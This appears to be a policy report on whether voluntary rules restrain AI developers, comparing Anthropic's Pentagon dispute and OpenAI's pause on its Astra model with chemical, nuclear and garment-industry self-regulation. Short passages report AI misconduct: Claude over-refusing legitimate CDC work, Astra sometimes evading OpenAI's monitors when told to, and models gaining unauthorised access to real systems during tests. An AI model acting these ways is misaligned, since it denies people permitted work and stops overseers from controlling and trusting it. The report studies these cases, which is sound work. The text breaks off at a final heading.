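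Those companies face the same demand. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. If one developer refuses the term and three accept it, the money goes to the other three, and the military may still be able to do everything it could have done otherwise. As with Project Maven, the public benefits only if the replacement is worse at the task the developer prohibited, or if the refusal leads other suppliers or Congress to adopt the same limit.

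### Who should decide what the military may do with AI?

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Lin describes the government's view that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, makes a democratic argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, saying that decisions about war belong to officials accountable to the president and the American people. Nobody elected Amodei, and voters cannot remove him if soldiers die because of his limits.

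The institute also argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a danger even if it does not intend sabotage. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. An officer under missile attack could hardly wait for a company's answer. If his account is accurate, the proposal is the best evidence for Hegseth's complaint that Anthropic wanted a veto over operations, though the company was offering a way to relax its limits.

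Anthropic first replied that it did not want to command anything. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help the department move to another supplier. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers to choose from. An elected government has the authority to decide what its army may do, but that doesn't oblige every company to help. A supplier that states its conditions before the sale leaves the government free to buy elsewhere. Lin stressed this freedom when she declined to make the Pentagon keep using Claude.

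The government answers that AI is different from an ordinary product. Its lawyers told Lin that the models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to inspect like hardware. Anthropic showed that it cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the department tests each model before use. But the D.C. Circuit replied that the military needs new versions, which Anthropic trains, and cannot use models that "remain trapped in amber". Testing might also miss a refusal that a model learned in training and shows only in certain situations.

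Similarly, in 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that a safety restriction can accidentally interrupt legitimate government work. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would secretly disable a military system, and Lin found no evidence in the government's record that it would.

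Accountability also involves more than a choice between officials and executives. The executive branch often relies on its own lawyers to decide what is lawful, sometimes in secret. Congress, which is also elected, could set legal limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that bind both the Pentagon and its suppliers. Until it does, a company's refusal may be one of the few outside checks on a new use. But a refusal is a poor substitute for a law, because the company chose its limits and can drop them without a vote.

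On balance, the government's argument justifies choosing a different supplier, and perhaps refusing any contract that requires permission during an operation, but not trying to ruin the company's unrelated business. The argument would be stronger if every capable developer imposed the same limits, because the government would then have no other supplier and a few executives really would be setting military policy.

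### A limit can survive the harm people fear

Anthropic's two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that act on their own, do not cover most of the military uses that worry its critics. For example, neither limit applied when American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Bot Mutiny describes press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of its technology in the operation. Amodei later confirmed to the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

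The war on Iran began on 28 February, a day after Hegseth announced the designation, and the military was still using Claude. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, which Palantir now supplies, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Claude was reportedly part of Maven at the time. Amodei said in June that the reported use did not breach Anthropic's limits and that a human makes the final decision.

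He may well be right about the wording, since Iranians are not Americans and a weapon is not fully autonomous if an officer approves the strike. But the wording does not specify how carefully the officer has to check. If one officer had approved 1,000 targets in 24 hours, each would have received about 86 seconds. With 20 officers working without a break, each target would have received about 29 minutes. Either arrangement would satisfy a rule that required only a human decision, but the danger to civilians would be very different. The number of people who reviewed the targets and the time they spent are not public.

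Someone who supported Anthropic's limits because she feared that AI would help kill civilians by mistake could therefore see the company keep its word and the harm occur anyway. A rule meant to prevent such deaths would have to cover the quality of human review, for example by requiring officers to check how old the intelligence behind each target is. It would also have to let someone outside the chain of command inspect the records.

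Nobody has publicly established that Claude contributed to the strike on the school. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, it had played. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. It is not known whether Claude summarised intelligence about the site, ranked it among other targets or played no part in the strike, and Anthropic cannot find out for itself because it has no access to the military's prompts.

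## Promises kept at a cost

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is one of several cases in which a group accepted a loss to follow a voluntary rule it had written. In 1974, molecular biologists postponed experiments they badly wanted to do. In 2025, Microsoft cut off service to part of a military customer, and in August 2026, OpenAI delayed work on its most powerful model. All of them were under other pressures at the time, which makes it harder to judge how much the rules contributed.

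### OpenAI's delay of Astra

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a goal. The next day the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

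OpenAI paused other work because of the Hugging Face break-in. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. The company held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical, and two days later it released the model.

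*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety. The company spoke of "great cost" but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers, and experts told Forlini that investigating the break-in had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing power. The lost time presumably mattered more than the money, though Astra came out only 27 days after the first warning.

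### What the framework required

OpenAI's conduct matches some parts of its Preparedness Framework better than others.

| What the framework called for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Begin work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding | Tightened security 25 days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical |
| Halt development of a Critical model until the company has specified suitable safeguards and security standards | Paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security rules and continued the rest |
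| Sufficiently reduce the risk of a Critical model during development as well as at release | Added safeguards in August and judged them sufficient for release on 1 September |
| Update the framework before any model reaches the Critical level (an expectation, not a promise) | Announced an update on 18 August and released Astra without it |

The second row is the hardest to judge. A strict reader would say that all development of Astra should have stopped on 7 August. OpenAI could reply that the halt applies to models that have reached the Critical level, and that it had written new security rules by the time it made that finding. On that reading, a company could avoid any halt by delaying the formal finding until its safeguards were ready. OpenAI's announcements also list individual measures without a Critical standard that outsiders could compare them with. OpenAI stopped less development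 than the strict reading requires, but it acted earlier than the most lenient reading requires.

According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's leaders also decided when the safeguards were sufficient, through the internal process described earlier. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used known tricks to get help with cyberattacks, while its predecessor refused 59%. OpenAI added other protections and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether 91.5% was enough, because the framework sets no required refusal rate.

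OpenAI was fairly open about what remained unsolved. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor but could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. A more cautious company might have waited until it could fix this.

### Did the framework or the incident cause the delay?

OpenAI gives its framework much of the credit, and some evidence supports this. The company had published the Critical level years before Astra existed, so its staff did not have to argue in August about whether a model this good at hacking deserved special treatment. OpenAI imposed extra requirements on Astra as soon as it suspected the model was Critical, even though Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

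OpenAI also made the finding despite some evidence against it. Irregular, an outside security company, did not see Astra successfully attack a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts had seen the model break into a well-protected browser and operating system, but a company determined to avoid the label could have cited Irregular's result as a reason not to apply it.

The evidence that the break-in prompted the measures is just as direct. OpenAI says it stopped training for two weeks after the break-in, and many of the new controls address weaknesses it exposed. Forlini reports that OpenAI told reporters the measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but a company about to sell shares to the public would prefer investors to see a planned policy.

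OpenAI had other selfish reasons to slow down. Several senior people in safety and ethics had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have gone without a pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The White House was preparing a process for reviewing models before release, and OpenAI voluntarily told officials about the delay (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill (Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). A second break-in would also have hurt OpenAI, not only strangers.

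The same framework had been the subject of an earlier dispute in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking its commitments when it launched a model rated High in cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). If the accusation was right, the written framework alone was not enough to make OpenAI keep its commitments. The company may also have lost some of the staff who defended the framework internally. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks at the end of July. OpenAI denies this, though both accounts agree that separate leaders now handle biological and cyber risks.

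The framework was also no longer purely voluntary. Fortune describes its commitments as legally binding under California law. OpenAI had said in May that the framework includes practices beyond its legal duties, so it is uncertain whether a court would have enforced the halt. But the company's lawyers had more reason to take the text seriously than in 2025.

Anthropic provides a rough comparison. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, and it too was preparing to sell shares. But in February it had withdrawn its promise to pause, and on 14 August it said that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI's framework mattered, because Anthropic's models had not broken out of a closed test environment and its safeguards may have been better. In November, Anthropic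 paused its general releases although its policy did not clearly require it to, so a developer can also slow down for other reasons.

Most likely, the break-in caused the halt in training, and the framework influenced what OpenAI did about Astra in particular. Each probably made the other more effective, because the break-in gave managers a vivid reason to obey a rule that some might otherwise have called theoretical, and the rule gave them a definite step to take.

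The short delay also helped. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that holding back a model costs a company $300 million a month and being trusted is worth $1.8 billion to it. The company will wait for up to six months. A four-week delay costs about $300 million, well below the value of trust, but a two-year halt would cost $7.2 billion. OpenAI's conduct in August is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if the safeguards took years to build. Freedman expects the length of such pauses to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify its models' behaviour.

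### The promised rewrite

OpenAI said in August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release. On 28 September, it proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. It was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". In November, it described its current safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, but no revised Preparedness Framework is known to have appeared by early December.

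The delay matters because OpenAI's current practices are in some respects stricter than its published rules, and it can relax those practices without amending the rules. Outsiders also can't read the standard OpenAI will apply to the next Critical model.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, apparently doubts that voluntary rules are enough. In an essay on 6 September, he argued that developers could not keep scaling at full speed for much longer because they had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough. He wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce safety commitments. Mink points out in the newsletter The Rundown that the essay does not give a numerical trigger for a pause or say how long it would last. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute had made a similar point about OpenAI's own pause in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling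 risks* (2026), saying that keeping humans in charge "will take more than a unilateral temporary pause".

### The biologists' moratorium of 1974

Half a century earlier, a group of scientists had also persuaded their competitors to pause. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues warned him that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed a fairly easy way to copy foreign DNA in bacteria, which meant that many laboratories could soon do similar work.

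In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in the journal Science on behalf of a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment:

- Giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that such bacteria did not already have.
- Joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

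The letter set no penalty for breaking the moratorium, but no violation is known. Some of the signatories were giving up work they had wanted to do. The signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and they proposed an international meeting for early the next year.

About 140 people, mostly scientists, held that meeting in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with journalists present. They replaced the moratorium with precautions that grew stricter with the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and bacteria bred to die outside them, and the most dangerous ones would stay off limits. The NIH turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Researchers with NIH money had to follow them or risk losing their grants. Private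 companies did not have to follow them, though many said they would.

Several features of the field made restraint easier than it is for AI developers. Only a few laboratories could do the work, and they depended on one another for materials. Cohen asked researchers who wanted his plasmid, a ring of DNA used to carry genes into bacteria, to promise not to use it for certain hazardous experiments. Cheating in secret also brought little benefit, because scientists gain from an experiment mainly by publishing it, and publication would have revealed the breach. An AI company, by contrast, can profit from a model for months without telling anyone how it trained or tested the model.

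Public funding also gave these scientists a reason to wait. Most of them needed grants from agencies that were already involved in writing the rules, and few had a product to sell. A scientist who waited lost perhaps a year's lead, and the main rivals were waiting too. Scientists also feared outside control. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, and members of Congress introduced bills to regulate the field, though none became law.

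Compliance became harder as the rewards grew. In early 1977 a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, was competing to copy the rat insulin gene, a step towards making human insulin in bacteria. Its researchers used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, but later destroyed the material and repeated the work with a certified one. The guidelines still had some effect, but the prospect of large commercial and scientific rewards had led to a breach within a year.

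How much the public gained is less clear. The experiments turned out to be much safer than many scientists had feared, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines within three years. Nobody knew this in 1974, and waiting did little harm, so the pause was not a mistake. Critics objected to the agenda at Asilomar, where the organisers concentrated on laboratory accidents and left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. The moratorium probably reduced the risk of an accident and helped scientists keep control of most decisions about their field.

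### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers from using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. Unlike the biologists, who acted before any known harm, the company enforced this rule only after journalists had shown it a breach. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, together with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls.

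Microsoft had reported in May that it found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its products to harm people in Gaza, though it admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own systems. After the Guardian's report, it hired an outside law firm for a second review. On 25 September Brad Smith, the company's president, announced that this review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft cut off the services involved.

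Smith acknowledged that the newspaper had helped. Microsoft's promise of privacy kept its reviewers from reading the customer's data, so they relied on business records such as accounts and emails. The journalists had sources who knew what the unit was doing. The privacy promise thus made it harder for Microsoft to enforce another of its promises. A company in this position may depend on leaks to discover a breach, unless it gives an independent inspector access that its own staff do not have.

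Microsoft was also under pressure from employees, some of whom had protested for more than a year against its work for the Israeli military. The company had fired several of them, so it was not eager to encourage such protests, but the Guardian's evidence made their complaint much harder to dismiss. Microsoft's own published rule also left it little room to argue that the reported conduct was acceptable.

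Microsoft sacrificed little. Its revenue was more than $280 billion in its 2025 financial year, and it kept its other contracts with the Israeli defence ministry, including work on cybersecurity. The unit's data was stored on Microsoft's own cloud, so the company could withdraw the services without anyone's permission. Anthropic had no such control over the copies of Claude that the Pentagon had installed.

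The effect on the people under surveillance was probably small too. The Guardian reported that the unit moved its data out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. If it did, the surveillance continued without Microsoft. The withdrawal may still have mattered as a precedent, because other suppliers and their customers now know that a large cloud company will sometimes enforce such a term against a government.

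### Conditions that made restraint easier

Four conditions recur in these cases, although none of the cases meets all of them perfectly.

| Condition | OpenAI, 2026 | Biologists, 1974–1976 | Microsoft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short or limited cost | Weeks of delay, though the framework set no limit | About seven months for many experiments, longer for others | Part of one customer's business |
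| A visible trigger | A public break-in, then internal tests that OpenAI chose to disclose | Two kinds of experiment named in advance | A detailed press report |
| An outside party watching | Press, officials and outside testers, but no outside judge of the safeguards | Colleagues, journals and public funders | Journalists, staff and an outside law firm |
| A path to resuming | OpenAI's own security rules | A conference planned from the start | None announced |

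The limit on cost seems to have mattered most, because everyone involved could see that the rule would not ruin them. Anthropic's withdrawn promise had no such limit, since its leaders thought a pause might last years. But a small cost is not enough by itself. OpenAI's Superalignment team needed only a modest share of the company's computing power and apparently never received it. Outsiders could not see how much the team was getting, and no event forced managers to decide.

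A visible trigger and an outside observer work in largely the same way, since both make it harder to pretend that the rule doesn't apply. Microsoft's case is the clearest example. The rule, the customer and the company's managers were the same in May as in September, and the main change was what outsiders knew. OpenAI's case is weaker evidence. The public knew about the break-in, but it learned about Astra's abilities only because OpenAI announced them.

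A way to resume work matters mainly when the stop is meant to be temporary. It lets people agree to pause without agreeing on how dangerous the work is, since they can settle that question later. The biologists had a date for their meeting and a funder ready to write rules. OpenAI set its own conditions, which made both stopping and resuming easier. Microsoft did not need a way to resume, because it was ending a forbidden use and could do without the revenue.

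These conditions are not strictly necessary. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand, it expected to lose billions of dollars and had no agreed way back, yet it kept its two limits. Conviction, staff support and the hope of winning in court may have made up for the missing conditions. The sample is also tiny, and it leaves out promises that companies kept without anyone noticing.

A code can include some of these conditions. A pause rule could name the event that starts the pause, require the company to give an outside body the test results, and set a date for deciding what to do next. But if the safeguards take years to build, no wording can shorten the wait, and a rule that ends the pause on a fixed date would end it before they were ready. In that case, a company needs rivals who are also waiting, as the biologists had, or a law that makes them wait.

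## What self-regulation achieved in chemicals, nuclear power and clothing

Chemical makers, nuclear utilities and clothing brands have spent decades trying to make rivals follow the same voluntary rules, usually after a disaster. The chemical industry's code probably prevented some accidents but seems not to have reduced pollution. American reactors became much safer, for several reasons. Clothing brands got thousands of dangerous factories repaired, but only after many brands had signed a contract that trade unions could enforce.

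### A chemical industry code without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Other chemical companies' share prices fell too, and polls found that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies. Canadian producers launched a code called Responsible Care in 1985. The main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it a few years later and made it a condition of membership. Jennifer Nash, who has compared such codes, observes that trade associations impose them only in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

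The American chemical industry's code listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies had to keep reducing their waste but could decide by how much. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could meet this requirement by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress every year. A board member of the industry association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

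King and Lenox could test the code because American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each factory's total with the total expected for its size and branch of the industry.

Companies that joined polluted more than comparable companies that did not, and they improved no faster afterwards. By one method, they improved more slowly. A second method, which checked whether a company's progress changed after it joined or left, showed no significant difference, but few companies joined or left. The whole industry's toxic releases fell by nearly half over the same period, so without non-members for comparison, the code could easily have seemed responsible.

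### Why dirtier companies joined

A code attracts bad companies if they gain more from membership than good ones do. In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (2003), which draws on his studies with King and with Nash, Lenox compares membership to insurance because a member can tell a court after an accident that it followed accepted practice.

As an invented example, suppose membership costs $1 million a year and halves the damages a company pays if it is sued. A clean company has a 1% chance each year of a lawsuit that would otherwise cost it $100 million, and a dirty company has a 5% chance. Membership saves the clean company an average of $0.5 million a year and the dirty one $2.5 million, so only the dirty company joins.

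Now suppose that inspectors enforce the code and a dirty company would have to spend $6 million a year to meet it. Cleaning up and joining would cost the company $7 million and save it only $4.5 million, including from avoided lawsuits, so it stays out. Membership then becomes a sign of good conduct, and clean companies may join for the customers and goodwill it brings.

Lenox distinguishes this adverse selection from moral hazard, in which companies make less effort once membership protects them. Companies outside a code can also benefit from its reputation without doing anything. In the chemical industry, these free riders were mostly small firms that the public hardly noticed.

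Companies also had reasons to join besides insurance. King and Lenox asked business students which companies they recognised, and found that well-known companies were more likely to be members. A famous company has a lot to lose from a competitor's accident, so it may be willing to do more than its share. But the association had few ways to make the other members do theirs. Competition law restricts the penalties that rivals may impose on each other, and a company that dislikes a penalty can leave.

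### Fewer accidents, but no less pollution

Because dirtier companies were more likely to join, a simple comparison of members with non-members can mislead. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, partly addressed this by looking at each company's other plants. In an example from an earlier version of their paper, local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow Chemical to join Responsible Care. Dow's plant in Louisiana would then be in the programme too, for a reason unrelated to its own pollution. Comparing plants like that one with similar plants outside the programme gives better evidence of what membership does.

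They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year at the average plant, so the increase would offset more than three years of that decline. The size of the effect is less certain than the absence of a benefit. An earlier version of the paper, using a somewhat different sample, found increases of 7–9% in pollution per employee, and only in some of its calculations. Before any adjustment, pollution per employee in that version had fallen faster at members' plants than elsewhere. The conclusion depends heavily on whether the researchers corrected properly for which companies joined.

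The same two economists reached a much more favourable result on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When the economists matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was 0.66. Even the smaller figure implied savings of $180 million a year.

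Both findings could be right. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and may kill its staff, so a manager who learns a safer method from another member has good reason to use it. But routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. The studies did not test this explanation, but it fits the earlier point that a company is more likely to keep a promise when breaking it would hurt the company itself.

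The trade association responded to criticism by requiring certification by independent auditors from 2005. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King names impartial checks as one feature of successful programmes and says a federal report credited his research with helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise". Later studies, however, found no discernible effect of certification on emissions (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*) and no significant effect on accidents (*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a working paper).

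| Study | Plants and period | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | Membership | Toxic releases fell no faster |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Membership | Toxic releases 15.9% higher |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Membership | 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants |
| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | Certification | No discernible effect on emissions |
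| *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* | 1,460 plants, 1995–2010 | Certification | No significant effect on accidents |

The results may have been disappointing because auditors check that a company has a system for setting environmental goals and measuring progress towards them, but do not require any particular level of emissions. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado describe the audits this way in a 2013 draft of their study. The law also covered 75% of the activities in Responsible Care by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, so there was less left for certification to improve.

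Audits of management systems can still be useful. The same draft cites two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for such systems, in which certified facilities cut pollution more than others. The risk for AI is that an auditor could confirm that a developer has a procedure for testing models without finding out whether the models are safe.

### Nuclear inspectors who also run reactors

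In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year the companies that operated American reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because each company's future depended on the worst-run plant in the country.

INPO carried out the kind of inspections that the chemical association had avoided. Around 2010, when 26 companies ran 104 reactors, it inspected every site once every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks at the plant, watching maintenance work and simulated emergencies. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry. People on loan for a single inspection could not come from the company being inspected.

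INPO graded each site from 1 to 5. At an annual conference, its president took the chief executives into a private room and showed them everyone's grades. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A plant graded 5 had to shut down, but none had received that grade since the late 1980s. The public did not see the grades, but the industry's mutual insurance company did, and it charged well-run plants less. The insurer would probably have dropped a company that left INPO, though none ever had.

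People disagree about why this worked. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes it to chief executives and tough private reviews rather than federal authority or costly penalties. Michael Morris, whose company owned the Cook nuclear station in Michigan, said that "CEO involvement is the key to the success of INPO". He added that he always knew how Cook's two reactors were doing but was less sure about two of his coal-fired units. Rees put more weight on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

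INPO's best-known success gives some support to both views. From late 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on duty. Dissatisfied with the owner's response, they kept writing to the company and returning to the plant. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to close. When the owner proposed a plan for reopening, a panel of industry executives convened by INPO condemned it, and several of the company's top managers lost their jobs. Industry peers had found the problem and helped to remove the people responsible, but that took years, and the order to shut the reactors down came from the regulator.

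Self-regulation can fail when the regulator does not step in. Electric utilities resisted federal rules on toxic coal ash and offered a voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off on regulating. In 2008 a dam at a coal-fired power station in Tennessee collapsed, releasing more than a billion gallons of ash and water. The station belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also ran nuclear plants as a member of INPO, so the same utility was under strict self-regulation for nuclear safety but weak self-regulation for coal ash.

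### What nuclear safety figures can show

Emergency shutdowns of American reactors became much rarer after the 1980s, and one measure of radiation accidents fell to about a sixth of its earlier level. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much. Every company joined, so researchers have no non-members to compare with the members, a problem that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note is common in concentrated industries. The NRC's tighter rules after Three Mile Island and operators' decades of experience may also have contributed.

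Safety also saved nuclear companies money. An INPO executive quoted in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million, so companies might have tried to prevent many of these shutdowns without any code.

The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. About 100 reactors running for 45 years add up to 4,500 reactor-years. If the chance of a meltdown were 1 in 4,500 per reactor-year, the chance of avoiding one for the whole period would still have been 37%. At a tenth of that risk, it would have been 90%. A clean record is therefore plausible at either rate, despite the tenfold difference in risk. There was also at least one near miss. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving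 only a thin inner lining, although both INPO and the NRC had been inspecting the plant.

INPO now has trouble getting new reactor companies to join. Camacho reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant is still a member, but only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors has joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit before the NRC had settled its own rules for small reactors. A start-up that has never run a reactor has not seen the savings that persuaded the utilities, and if it has little reputation to protect, it may think membership would mainly mean more paperwork.

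The NRC plans to reduce its inspections, and its chairman has defended this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. He calls INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". That may be true, but if Rees was right, the industry polices itself well partly because the NRC is watching, so fewer inspections could make that self-policing less effective.

### Clothing codes before and after Rana Plaza

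Western clothing brands began writing codes for their suppliers in the 1990s, after reports of child labour and dangerous factories. They usually paid auditors to visit the factories. Richard Locke and colleagues, who studied audits of more than 800 of Nike's suppliers in the 2000s, found that monitoring alone had achieved little. A brand that demanded safer conditions often also demanded low prices and fast delivery, and a supplier that failed to meet any of these demands could lose the next order.

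On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Cracks had appeared the day before, but managers had ordered staff back to work. Auditors had checked at least two of the factories inside against a code that many European retailers used. The code did not cover the strength of the building, so an auditor could have applied it correctly and still missed the danger.

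Within weeks, brands and two global union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Companies joined voluntarily, but once they signed, they were legally bound for five years. They had to help ensure that their suppliers could afford repairs, and they had to stop buying from any that refused to make them. The unions could take a company to arbitration and ask a court to enforce the result. The Accord's engineers published their inspection reports, so workers could read what was wrong with their building.

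More than 200 companies signed the Accord, which eventually covered about 1,600 factories with some two million workers. By October 2014 engineers had inspected about 1,100 factories and found more than 80,000 hazards, such as locked exits and overloaded floors. By 2018 factories had fixed roughly 85% of the hazards inspectors had found, but most factories were behind schedule and many still had expensive work to finish. The unions brought two arbitration cases, and in one a brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs at more than 150 factories.

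Money, engineers and the threat of losing orders may have mattered as much as the right to go to arbitration under the Accord's binding contract. A second group of mainly North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, set up their own programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, and gave unions no comparable power to enforce it. The Alliance reported in 2018 that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs. That figure is not directly comparable with the Accord's, because the Alliance was smaller, assessed its own work and included some factories that also supplied Accord members. The contract's particular advantage was that it kept brands paying after press coverage had faded.

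Even a strong agreement protects people only from the dangers it covers. In July 2017 a boiler exploded at a factory covered by the Accord and killed 13 people. The Accord's inspections had not included boilers.

### Who follows through, and on what

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel studied when companies keep a promise to police themselves. They looked at American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised the government to look for and report their own violations. A facility was more likely to follow through if regulators inspected it and its competitors often, and less likely if it had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law.

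In the pre-emption model described earlier, companies restrain themselves to avoid a law. The finding about threats suggests that a threat may get companies to make promises but not to keep them. Companies that volunteer without being threatened may simply be more conscientious, so the finding doesn't show that regulators should stop making threats. The finding about inspections is easier to apply. Frequent inspections seem to support self-regulation, though Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

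Alcohol marketing codes show how a company can follow a rule that fails to protect the public. *Industry self-regulation of alcohol marketing* (Noel, Babor and Robaina, 2017) reviewed 96 publications from several countries. Every study that examined the content of advertisements found material that could harm children or adolescents. Young people's exposure to alcohol advertising had grown over time, even as companies complied better with their own limits on it.

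The way those limits work helps explain this. The main American codes allow an advertisement if at least 71.6% of the expected audience is old enough to drink. A programme with 10 million viewers, a quarter of them under age, meets the standard, and the advertisement reaches 2.5 million under-age viewers. A programme with one million viewers, 40% of them under age, fails it, although the advertisement would reach only 400,000 of them. A company that moved its advertising from the second programme to the first would comply better and reach about six times as many under-age viewers.

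### Which of these conditions hold for AI

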